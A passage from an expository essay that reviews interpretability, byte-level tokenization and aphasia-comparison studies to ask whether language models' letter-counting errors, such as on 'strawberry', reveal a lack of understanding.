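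The models spelled better than their input embeddings alone would suggest. In three of the models, probes identified a token's first letter from its embedding more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell with each later letter, faster than the models' own accuracy did. In Amber, the probes did badly even on the first letter, although Amber itself got that letter right more than 94% of the time.

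Probes did much better on later layers, with accuracy rising sharply at what Hiraoka and Inui call a "breakthrough" layer, a little under halfway through LLaMA3-8B. In three of the four models, this layer also drew more heavily than any other on the token to be spelled. The models therefore seem to rebuild most of a spelling as they write it, rather than reading it directly from the embedding.

The late-layer results should be read cautiously because these probes read the model's state just before it wrote each letter. By then, a state close to the output has to contain the letter the model is about to write. The letters already written also make the next one easier to predict, since "t, o" narrows down what comes next in "token". In a more direct experiment, Hiraoka and Inui switched off the 100 units in LLaMA3-8B that most influenced each letter. The model's spelling got worse, especially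 from the third letter on, so those units must have contributed to the spelling, regardless of what a probe could read from them.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, separated the information that comes with a word from the information that appears only when someone asks for it. They gave 16 models a sentence containing no question, such as *The word "cat" appears in this sentence*, and probed the numbers representing "cat". In every model, the probes identified the word's first, last and most frequent letters better than a baseline given only simple facts about the word, such as its length.

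About 73% of the last-letter information that the probes found in the word was already in the embedding. That figure is a share of what the probes could find, not of the whole spelling, so it need not contradict Hiraoka and Inui. Both studies are consistent with embeddings that contain part of a spelling.

When a prompt asked about the word, more information about it appeared in the later layers, at the point where the model produces its answer. The increase was greater in larger models. The answer position contained less information about the last letter than the word itself did in Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but more in Phi-4, which has 14 billion. Probes could barely detect a word's length in its own tokens, but they could find it at the answer position when the prompt asked for it. Looking only at the word would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the model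 could not work out its length.

### The right count behind a wrong answer

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the correct letter count inside models that gave the wrong one. They asked small models, with two to nine billion parameters, to complete prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The models did little better. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", and the Llama models answered almost at random. Versions trained to follow instructions were right only about 40% of the time.

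Probes at the end of the word recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model then answered wrongly. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues concluded that models often compute the right count and then override it.

To see where this might happen, they used a "logit lens", which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer and shows which answer that layer would favour. They tracked the gap between the probability of the model's eventual answer and that of the correct one:

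gap = P(answer given) − P(correct answer)

The gap grew mainly in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30%, compared with 7% in Llama 3.2 3B.

This is weaker evidence of suppression than it seems. Datta and colleagues measured the gap only on questions that the models got wrong. On those questions, the wrong answer must end up more probable than the correct one, so the gap had to become positive somewhere. Its late growth shows where the wrong answer pulled ahead, but not that the correct answer had been more probable until then.

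They also used activation patching, which tests causes by changing the model's internal state. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt, such as one asking for the a's in "apple", and save its internal numbers.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt that changes the answer, such as one asking for the p's in "apple".
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one component's numbers with those saved from the first.
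4. Measure how far the model moves back towards the clean prompt's answer.

If Δ is how strongly the model favours the clean prompt's correct answer over the alternatives, the effect of the replacement is:

restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

A value of 1 means the component fully restores the preference, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it pushes the model away from the right answer. One component in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a value of around −0.10 to −0.15, which is consistent with suppression. No component seemed to specialise in carrying letters from the word to the answer.

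To get a usable scale, Datta and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model favoured the right answer to the clean prompt. The model's answers to these questions least need explaining. For a model that nearly always answers "1", the right answer to these questions is probably 1, so the experiment may do little to explain why the model miscounts when the answer is 2 or 3.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

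The probes may also have detected word length instead of the count, since words with three *e*'s tend to be longer than words with one. A probe that detects only length can therefore beat chance. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) criticizes earlier work for not accounting for length, even though a ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an *e* than a three-letter one.

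Datta and colleagues tested their probes on new words and argued that this made further controls unnecessary. Testing on new words prevents a probe from memorising the answers, but a clue like length works just as well on new words. Acharya and colleagues' probes for counting tasks did no better than the word-only baseline until the researchers chose words for which length and similar clues were useless. The probes could then detect a small amount of information about how many different letters a word had. Length alone probably can't explain accuracy above 80%, but nobody knows how much it contributes.

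Even if a probe can read the true count, the model may not use it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use that information for anything. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in models that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the model representing the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count.

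*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reached a similar result for true-or-false judgments. It compared the internal features that a probe used with those that most affected the model's answer. Some were the same, but many of the probe's features mainly helped predict the answer and did little to produce it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore doesn't count probing alone as an explanation of how a model works.

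A probe's findings differ from the evidence that AN understood "kangaroo", which came from what she said about the animal. With a probe, the researcher extracts the information, and the model may be unable to use it in any task. The best evidence that models have usable knowledge of letters is still that they can spell words out when asked.

### Adding the letters to the input

If the missing letters are the problem, putting them into the input should help. Rabe and colleagues did this by giving every possible byte, the unit in which computers store text, its own embedding. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. They added up the embeddings of a token's first 16 bytes, each adjusted to show its position, and averaged the result with the token's usual embedding. The model still receives "berry" as a single number, but the embedding for that number now includes the letters.

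Each pair of models, one with the change and one without, trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference in training data can't explain the results. In the largest models, with about 800 million parameters, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting a letter and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. The ordinary model counted two r's in "strawberry", and the modified one counted three.

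Neither model reversed any of the 100 words correctly. Both tended to write the word forwards, giving "wheat" instead of "taehw". Rabe and colleagues conclude that reversing a word takes a procedure as well as knowledge of its letters. That is plausible, but a model that copies the word may not have understood what "reversed" meant. Pairing the task with one that asked for the words in a sentence in reverse order, as *CUTE* did for other operations, would have helped settle this.

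The extra letters had only a small effect on other abilities. Most general scores rose slightly. On a science test, for example, the score rose from 67.6% to 71.6%. Rabe and colleagues estimate that the change helped about as much as 8% more computing power would. Both models were too small to do much better than guessing on MMLU, so we can't conclude much about advanced knowledge from them.

Other researchers have trained models to read bytes from the start, with mixed results. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), models that read bytes inserted letters correctly more than 99% of the time, compared with 17% to 32% for similar models that read tokens. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte model was better than a token model at spelling words out, but inserted letters correctly only 7.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the token model. It was also worse at the equivalent tasks with whole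 words. Its failures can't all be due to hidden letters, because it could read every letter. The models in *Byte Language Models* had received extra training on example answers before the test, which may account for part of the difference between the two papers' results.

### A large model converted to read bytes

These models are small or untested on difficult subjects, so they can't show what happens to a capable model's understanding when it gains access to letters. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.8-27B, which was already good at mathematics and examinations, and cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, leaving the 256 possible bytes and some special markers. They kept the rest of the network as a starting point and trained it further, because it had rarely processed text in this form. The converted model receives "strawberry" as ten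 separate letters.

The table gives the percentage of questions that each version answered correctly without thinking. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, and C-Eval consists of Chinese examination questions.

| Test | Original model | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| *CUTE*, average of 14 tasks | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| Inserting a letter | 21.2 | 44.2 |
| Replacing a letter | 37.2 | 71.2 |
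| Inserting a word | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| Choosing the word closer in spelling | 68.0 | 84.5 |
| Choosing the word closer in meaning | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.4 | 78.1 |
| MATH-500 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| C-Eval | 88.1 | 83.4 |
| Choosing a Chinese character that sounds the same | 96.5 | 57.5 |

The two word-choice tasks are especially useful to compare because they have the same form. The byte version got about 66 more of the 400 spelling questions right than the original, but about six fewer of the 400 meaning questions. If difficulty with letters came from a poor grasp of meaning, both scores should have improved.

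The meaning task is easy, so the original model had little room to improve on it. MMLU-Pro is more informative because the original got about a fifth of the questions wrong. The byte version scored 1.3 points lower there, a difference that could come from the choice of questions (95% interval −3.3 to +0.7). The same is true of its small gain on MATH-500 (−1.6 to +3.2).

Both versions spelled every word correctly, so the conversion mainly improved the model's use of letters rather than its knowledge of them. Even with access to the letters, the byte version failed at more than half of the insertions.

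### What the conversion damaged

The byte version's drop on C-Eval is too large for the choice of questions to explain (−6.5 to −3.0). It also became worse at following detailed instructions when it answered without thinking. The biggest loss was on Chinese characters with the same pronunciation. Of the byte version's 85 wrong answers, 71 were option A, which suggests that it often chose the first option when it didn't know the answer.

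A Chinese character takes three bytes, so the byte version had to relearn how to connect each three-byte group to what the original model had learned about the character. Its scores for pronunciation and for counting pen strokes also fell. Thinking raised its score for matching sounds to 88%, but the original scored 99% with thinking. Removing a token can therefore remove knowledge attached to it, including knowledge unrelated to letters.

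These losses qualify the claim that the conversion did not affect understanding, at least in Chinese. But the byte version did worse than the original on the Chinese examination while doing much better at deleting, replacing and swapping Chinese characters, so the results don't support the idea that letter skills and understanding are one ability.

The extra training makes it harder to explain why letter skills improved. About 40% of the text that the model learned to produce during conversion came from conversations about dictionary entries, and the original model had no such training. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, included the comparison that Zhang and colleagues lacked. They converted a smaller model, Olmo 3 7B, to read bytes, and gave a version that still read tokens further training on the same data. The original scored 56.9% on *CUTE*, the further-trained token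 version 72.9%, and the byte version 78.6%. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore came without the switch from tokens to bytes.

Their training data included exercises in the style of *CUTE*, so training may have mattered less for Qwen. But the effect is large enough that bytes may not explain all of Qwen's 8.8-point gain. Whether the cause was bytes or practice matters less for the inference from spelling to understanding, because in either case the letter skills improved without a corresponding improvement in mathematics or general knowledge.

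Zhang and colleagues also converted the model only once, so their intervals reflect variation from the choice of questions but not variation between conversions.

With thinking, the two versions were much closer on *CUTE*, at 89.4% for the original and 91.2% for the byte version. The byte version did worse on one task, choosing the word closer in spelling, where it scored 48% and the original scored 67%. But it ran out of space before finishing in 53 of its 100 attempts, compared with 33 for the original. Those figures almost exactly match the number of wrong answers, so nearly all the failures may have been unfinished attempts. The lower score therefore doesn't show that reading letters made the model worse at comparing spellings.

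### Concepts without their names, and copying without answers

The conversion had two training stages, and the model had an unusual gap after the first. Zhang and colleagues tested the model in five ways on 12 technical terms, including "gradient descent" and "hash table".

| What the model had to do | Correct out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Give the Chinese term for an English one | 0 |
| Give the English term for a Chinese one | 6 |
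| Answer in Chinese when asked in Chinese | 6 |
| Answer in Chinese when asked in English | 11 |
| Answer when asked in Chinese, with the English term in brackets | 12 |

The model answered nearly all the questions about these concepts when the English term was available, even when it had to answer in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model still had the knowledge but had lost the connection between it and the Chinese words. A test of Chinese terms alone would have suggested that the model knew none of these concepts.

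This resembles the case of KW, who often failed to understand a word he heard but understood it when he read it. In both cases, the usual way of reaching a concept had failed but another still worked. The evidence is weaker for the model, since Zhang and colleagues tested only 12 terms and judged the answers by hand.

After 3,000 steps of the second stage, the model gave all 12 Chinese terms correctly. It had scored both 0 and 12 on the same terms at the same point in its training, which is better evidence that it had kept the concepts throughout than its quick recovery is. The second stage included encyclopedia and dictionary text, from which it could have relearned some of them.

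The finished byte version showed almost the reverse pattern in some other languages. Zhang and colleagues tested it in 22 languages, although the conversion had used only Chinese and English text. It copied a sentence perfectly in all 22. When it answered without thinking first, it named the right capital city in only 13, while the original model did so in all 22. Asked in Hindi for the capital of India, the byte version answered "Hindi".

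Perfect copying therefore didn't show whether the model could answer a simple question, just as accurate repetition can mislead a doctor about how much someone with transcortical sensory aphasia understands. The model may have understood some of the questions but been unable to write the answers, since its translations into several of these languages were also full of loops and jumbled words. One question per language is too few to tell whether the model failed to understand the question or failed to write the answer.

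### Damaging a model and comparing it with patients

These resemblances between models and patients are informal, but Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested one systematically in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. They compared how 88 people with aphasia after a stroke and LLaVA 1.6, a model that can describe images, named the same 175 pictures. To imitate brain damage, the researchers added varying amounts of random noise to the connections in one layer of the model at a time, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

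In many accounts of naming, the speaker first uses meaning to select a word and then assembles its sounds. Someone who says "dog" for "cat" has probably gone wrong at the first stage, and someone who says "mat" at the second. LLaVA writes its answers and has no stage for assembling sounds. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that the damaged model would resemble the patients in errors that depend on choosing a word, but not in those that depend on its sound.

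They measured the resemblance picture by picture. A high correlation for "dog"-type errors, for example, means that the patients and the model usually made such errors on the same pictures.

| Response to a picture of a cat | Correlation between patients and model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The correct name | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| An unrelated word | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| No answer | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
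| A word related in both meaning and sound, such as "rat" | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| An invented word that sounds like the right one | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| A word related in meaning, such as "dog" | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| A real word that only sounds similar, such as "mat" | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| An invented word that doesn't sound like the right one | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

Six of the eight categories were significantly correlated, including correct answers. Yang and colleagues had expected the other two to differ. Those two can't be explained by how rarely patients made an error, because patients made "mat"-type errors more than twice as often as "dog"-type ones. Random noise is also an unlikely explanation, because the model's results hardly varied between repetitions.

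The division between the two groups is less clear than it looks from the significance tests. The intervals for "dog"-type and "mat"-type errors overlap, so the real difference could be small. Invented words that sound like the right one also depend on sound, yet they were correlated. Yang and colleagues made no firm prediction about this category, and afterwards suggested that patients and the model both failed on difficult items, but for different reasons.

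That explanation could apply to the other categories too. The patients and the model both had trouble with "stethoscope" and "microscope", which are less common words than "cat" or "ball". If both do worse on rare words, their scores will be correlated even if they choose words in different ways. Yang and colleagues also found that, leaving aside failures to answer, the patients' most common kind of error on a picture never matched the model's. The model often failed to recognise the picture, so some of its mistakes weren't about language.

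The argument also assumes that a model without a stage for producing sounds has no useful information about them, which is doubtful. The original Qwen model almost always identified Chinese characters with the same pronunciation, even though it answered only in writing. LLaVA is a different model and may have less information about sound, but researchers would need to test this rather than infer it from the model's design.

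### How far the comparison with patients can go

An earlier study by the same group, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), found that damaging a model could reproduce the mix of errors that individual patients made. "Mat"-type errors were again a partial exception, because the model made them much less often than the patients whose errors were mainly of that kind. A similar mix is weaker evidence of a common cause than errors on the same pictures, because the totals for each type of error can match even if the model and the patient fail on different pictures.

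How closely a damaged model resembles a patient also depends on how researchers damage it. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) identified the parts of each model most closely linked to two types of aphasia, then disrupted them. This produced a more aphasia-like decline than disrupting the same number of randomly chosen parts. The result shows that these parts affect the symptoms, but some resemblance was to be expected because the researchers chose them for their link to aphasia.

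In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set parts of five small text models to zero and checked 112,426 of their outputs for symptoms of aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared, but in largely different combinations than in people. A doctor who sees one symptom of a familiar syndrome can often predict others, but these results suggest that the same predictions would be unreliable for a model.

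Artificial damage is therefore best for testing whether a proposed cause could produce a given pattern of errors. If a model without a stage for processing sound makes the same "dog"-type errors on the same pictures as patients do, that stage isn't necessary for the pattern. Similarly, Plaut's network produced a double dissociation without separate modules, which showed that separate modules aren't necessary for one. Such results don't show that patients' errors have the same cause as the network's.

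There is also a problem with applying the names of human disorders to models. Some people can write but not read after brain damage, and others can read but not write. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to test whether language models could lose one ability and keep the other, and found that the usual measures made part of the comparison impossible. The test of production was whether the model wrote the right word *w*. If it always writes its most probable word, then success means that, for every other word *v*:

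P(*w*) ≥ P(*v*)

A model passed the comprehension test if it gave *w* a higher probability than one particular wrong word. Any model that passes the first test also passes this one, because it gives *w* a higher probability than every other word. On these tests, then, no amount of damage could produce a model that writes the word but fails to recognise it.

Researchers can test a patient's reading and writing separately because they use different inputs and outputs, but in a language model both scores come from the same set of probabilities. Someone who didn't notice this might report that reading and writing always fail together in language models, and take it as a discovery about how they work. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the behavioural comparison for this and other reasons, and describes the remaining parallel with the brain as "analogy, not homology".

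## Whether a spelling error counts against understanding

Someone who thinks that "strawberry" exposes a lack of understanding could accept all of these experiments and still say that a system that really understood the word would get its letters right. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out the general form of this argument, which they call the "robustness strategy". They compare it to the case of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor should start to suspect that the student has been cheating or has memorised the answers. Applied to the strawberry question, the argument goes:

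1. A model that understands a word can do any task for which understanding the word is enough.
2. Understanding "strawberry" is enough for counting its r's.
3. The model miscounts the r's.
4. Nothing explains the miscount better than a lack of understanding.
5. So the model probably doesn't understand "strawberry".

People can understand words they have never learned to spell, so understanding "strawberry" is not enough for counting its r's. One could reply that knowing a word includes knowing its spelling, as it does in Perfetti's lexical quality hypothesis. By that definition, a misspelling would show incomplete knowledge of the word, but it wouldn't show whether the speller knows what the fruit is.

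It's also too strict to expect a capable system never to fail. People often judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone, but as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, psychologists don't conclude from this that people can't reason about probability. In their own version of the argument, a failure should only make us less confident that the model has the ability. How much less depends on what else could have caused the failure.

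Even a sound conclusion about one word would not extend to understanding in general. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the assumption that a system has a mental ability either at a human level or not at all. People who assume this can treat a single failure as proof that the whole ability is missing.

### How far an error should change someone's mind

By Bayes' rule, a spelling error is evidence against understanding only to the extent that it is more likely from a writer who doesn't understand the concept than from one who does. This table uses invented figures to show how much difference that makes.

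| Invented case | Error rate without understanding | Error rate with understanding | Chance of no understanding before the error | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the meaning makes the error more likely | 80% | 30% | 50% | 73% |
| The same error, from someone who very probably understands | 80% | 30% | 10% | 23% |
| The error has nothing to do with meaning | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
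| The error requires some grasp of the meaning | 1% | 10% | 50% | 9% |

In the top row, the error is about 2.7 times as likely without understanding, so even odds become 2.7 to 1 against understanding, or a 73% chance that the writer doesn't understand. The same error changes the conclusion less when there was already good evidence that the writer understood, as there is for a teacher who has talked to BT, the bright 15-year-old who wrote "kichin". The bottom row resembles the patient who wrote the word for "birds" on hearing the word for "wing".

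Correct spellings are also evidence about understanding. If people who don't understand a word spell it correctly 20% of the time, and people who understand it spell it correctly 70% of the time, a correct spelling would lower the chance that the writer doesn't understand the word from 50% to 22%. Anyone who counts misspellings against a writer should also count correct spellings in their favour.

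Several errors are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate causes. Two independent errors of the kind in the top row would raise the chance that the writer lacks understanding from 50% to 88%. But a dyslexic writer's errors mostly have the same cause, so the tenth error adds very little evidence beyond the first. A hundred screenshots of chatbots miscounting letters are weak evidence for the same reason.

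Nobody can measure how often language models make spelling errors on words they understand and on words they don't, because that would require one group of models known to understand a word and another known not to. Researchers can only use other tests as a substitute for that knowledge. Llama 3 did better than InternLM 2 on general knowledge and arithmetic but much worse at counting letters, and training it to count barely changed its other scores. For models like these, a miscount seems to provide almost no evidence about understanding.

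A spelling error may be slightly stronger evidence of poor understanding when nobody knows which model made it. Older and smaller models tend to be worse both at spelling and counting letters and at exams, so a miscount from an unknown chatbot slightly raises the chance that the chatbot is a weak one. The miscount loses most of its value as evidence once the observer knows the model and how well it does on other tests.

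### What the strawberry question tests

A wrong letter count could mean that the model lacks any of four things. Each can be tested separately.

| What might be missing | A separate test |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the word refers to | Ask which of several fruits has its seeds on the outside |
| Knowledge of the word's letters | Ask the model to spell the word |
| The procedure of counting | Ask how many items there are in a list |
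| Awareness of its own limits | Ask how sure it is, and compare this with how often it is right |

The strawberry question tests knowledge of letters and counting, but not knowledge of the fruit. Someone could answer the same question about an invented word like "gum-prid". A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the mistake was in the letters or the counting, and a model may have both abilities but fail to combine them.

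Letter tasks can still reveal how a model carries out a procedure. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Thomas McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Someone who decoded each letter by the same rule would do about equally well on both. People also miss typing errors in predictable sentences, but a gap this large suggests that GPT-4 relied partly on how likely a sentence was. Later reasoning models did much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affected them.

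ChatGPT's voice mode kept saying that "seventeen" has three e's even after spelling it correctly. The repeated error is stronger evidence of a problem with counting or self-correction than a single miscount would be, because it leaves fewer harmless explanations. But it is no stronger as evidence that the model misunderstands what the word means.

If the model failed because it couldn't abandon its first answer, the failure had little to do with letters. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a similar problem with an old riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". Models learned that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some kept giving this answer even when the mother in the riddle had died. People make a comparable mistake when they say Moses took two of each animal on the ark, without noticing that the name should be Noah.

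One could check by giving the same model the separated letters in a new conversation, where it hasn't already answered "three". If it then counted four e's, its problem in the video was probably with revising an answer. If it still counted three, the problem was more likely its counting.

Poor awareness of mistakes may matter beyond spelling. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example. They scored inconsistency from 0, for a model whose answers were always consistent, to 1, for one that did no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, but two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04.

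Some models therefore judged their own work unreliably even when no letters were involved, whereas BT recognised most of his misspellings as wrong. A model that makes the same errors without noticing them is harder to rely on, even if it understands the words just as well.

### Competence, performance and what can get in the way

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence and performance in 1965. As Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*, competence is a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar. Performance is how the speaker actually uses that knowledge, which also depends on memory, attention and slips of the tongue. Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applied the distinction to machines and called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which superficial constraints don't disadvantage either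 the human or the machine.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for success on a task under ideal conditions. This definition does not assume that a model has humanlike knowledge. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often suspect models of something like cheating but rarely ask whether a failure is more like panic.

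They call the things that can hide competence "auxiliary factors" and describe three kinds. One is a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has learned that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. If they ask it to answer "1" or "2" for the better sentence, it also has to understand the question and report its choice in the right form. The researchers can avoid this extra demand by checking which sentence the model assigns a higher probability.

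A test may require counting even when it is meant to measure something else. Models did well on puzzles in which they had to change one string of letters in the same way as another, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required the models to count positions in the alphabet, which they did badly. Webb and colleagues may well be right about analogies, but the same mistakes would count against a model on a test of counting, so whether a demand is extra depends on which ability the examiner wants to measure.

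Another factor is how much computation the model can do before it answers. Someone who can't do a sum in their head may manage it on paper. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can go over a problem repeatedly without writing anything down. It had to work out what was too big when someone needed larger jars to put glow sticks in. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", but after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". Similarly, GPT-4o counted letters almost perfectly when it reasoned first, although it wrote its reasoning down.

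The remaining factor is interference between processes inside the model. Some small networks have learned a general method for adding numbers as on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2, but memorised answers interfered with it, so for a while the networks still got new sums wrong. The suppressed letter counts reported by Datta and colleagues would be another example if the evidence for suppression were stronger.

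Grzankowski and colleagues add tokenization to the list of explanations. They compare miscounting the letters in "strawberry" to a limitation of perception. The comparison fits errors in locating a letter better than it fits miscounting, which can persist even when every letter has its own token.

### When a failure does show a lack of competence

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models have no gap between competence and performance, so their failures are failures of competence. Many people are confused at first by "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but with more time they can often work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. ChatGPT misread a similar sentence and did no better when Katzir asked it to think longer. He attributed the error to its knowledge rather than to a shortage of time or memory.

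Katzir's test is a good one, but models have since passed it on some tasks. o4-mini found fewer than half of the diagonal lines on a game board at a lower reasoning setting and nearly all of them at a higher one. The same model did better with more time, so by Katzir's test many of its earlier errors were performance errors. Other failures still fit his view. For example, models miscounted long lists of identical letters, and more thinking often barely helped.

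Katzir also asked ChatGPT which of two sentences was better English, and it chose the ungrammatical one. Hu and Levy argue that this kind of question can underestimate what a model has learned, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). They tested six models on grammar, word prediction and whether sentences made sense, such as whether an archer is more likely to release an arrow or an interview. The models generally did as well or better when the test used their probabilities instead of their answers to questions.

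Hu and Levy couldn't test ChatGPT this way because OpenAI didn't give access to the necessary probabilities. Katzir also cited earlier work in which four other models failed on the same grammatical rule. Hu and Levy's results therefore weaken his example but don't refute his conclusion about that rule.

Millière doubts that an unfair test creates a gap between competence and performance in the sense Chomsky's followers intend. He thinks a closer match would be a model with two internal processes competing to control its answer. The distinction matters for linguists who want to use models to study human grammar, but it matters less for judging a wrong letter count, because a badly designed test can mislead us whatever we call the problem.

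*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues more generally that human language works in a fundamentally different way from language models. If so, models may be poor guides to how people speak and understand. But a model could still have a general method for solving a problem, even one different from the method people use. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that adds numbers correctly using a different procedure from ours.

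A more serious worry is that a defender could use auxiliary factors to excuse any failure, for instance by saying that the question was confusing or that the model needed more time. Such an excuse is useful only if it implies a prediction that could be wrong. If hidden letters are the problem, making them visible should help. The letter insertions that the byte version of Qwen still got wrong therefore need another explanation.

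The change has to remove the obstacle without giving away the answer. If an examiner spells out "strawberry" and the model then counts three r's, the model has shown that it can count the letters, but not that it knew the spelling. The result is more informative if the model spells the word itself. Comparisons between people and models also have to give both similar help. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received training. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

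Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested a more specific prediction. They start from research on children, who may fail a task because they don't understand the question or can't remember all its parts. Babies of six to nine months can look towards an object that someone names, long before they can say the word. Hu and Frank predicted that extra demands would also cause more trouble for less capable models, and measured this as a gap:

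demand gap = score on the easier version − score on the more demanding version

Hu and Frank gave language models two versions of tasks meant to test the same ability. In one example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Models either had to work out the price of the coat ($1.50) or choose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one ($3). Hu and Frank also compared asking models about grammar with checking the probabilities they assigned to sentences. The gap in performance between versions was generally larger in models that were smaller or had less training.

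A larger gap doesn't always mean more hidden knowledge. A model that guesses between two prices will be right half the time, but it will rarely guess the right price without options. Guessing alone could therefore produce a gap in a weak model. The grammar comparison is better evidence because both versions involve choosing between two sentences. Strong models may have smaller gaps because they score close to 100% on both versions.

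According to Millière and Rathkopf, looking inside the model is the most direct check, because researchers can sometimes see whether another process is interfering. The case for excusing an error is strongest when removing the supposed obstacle improves performance and evidence from inside the model shows how. If the model still fails after researchers remove each likely obstacle, the best explanation is that it lacks competence.

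### Arguments from meaning

The best-known recent sceptical argument that doesn't rely on spelling is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's "octopus test", from 2020. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes two people stranded on separate islands who send messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander needs help fighting off a bear, it can't give useful advice because it has never encountered the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, however large it becomes.

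Language models learn from much more than two people's conversations, including a great deal of text about bears, so a modern chatbot can give sensible advice where the octopus could not. Bender and Koller therefore have to show that even good advice isn't enough for understanding if the system has no contact with bears or anything else in the world.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody can point to justice or a prime number, or see a quark, but people understand these ideas through their connections to other ideas. A model could learn many of the same connections from text. This reply is most convincing for a concept like "prime number", which we can define entirely in terms of other numbers. It is less convincing for "strawberry", because a person who has eaten one seems to know something about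 the taste that no description provides.

Some experiments suggest that text can teach a model more about the physical world than one might expect. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid written out as text. GPT-3 could then use related words that weren't in the examples, even when the grid was rotated. It failed when the researchers scrambled which word went with which direction, so it seems to have learned how the directions are related.

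*The Grounding Gap* (2026), which is less favourable to Piantadosi and Hill, compared how people and 21 models connected abstract concepts with things such as bodily sensations and social life. Models agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another, and larger models weren't reliably closer to people. If understanding requires humanlike associations, this result is a problem for Piantadosi and Hill's reply, which seems strongest for abstract concepts. But two people can have different associations with "justice" and still agree about what it means, so the result doesn't show that the models misunderstood the concepts.

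Many current models also learn from images, and some act as agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of an agent that deletes a file, then tries to open it and fails. Unlike the octopus, the agent gets some feedback from the world about what "delete" means. Most of that feedback still reaches the agent as text, and it changes the model only if developers use it in later training.

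Researchers can test defining, recognising, classifying and reasoning, but a sceptic may think that understanding requires more. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that models have "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains", but lack the body, continuous learning and stable internal state that humanlike understanding would require. People can reasonably disagree about whether understanding requires these things, but counting letters doesn't test for any of them.

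### Models that define a concept and misapply it

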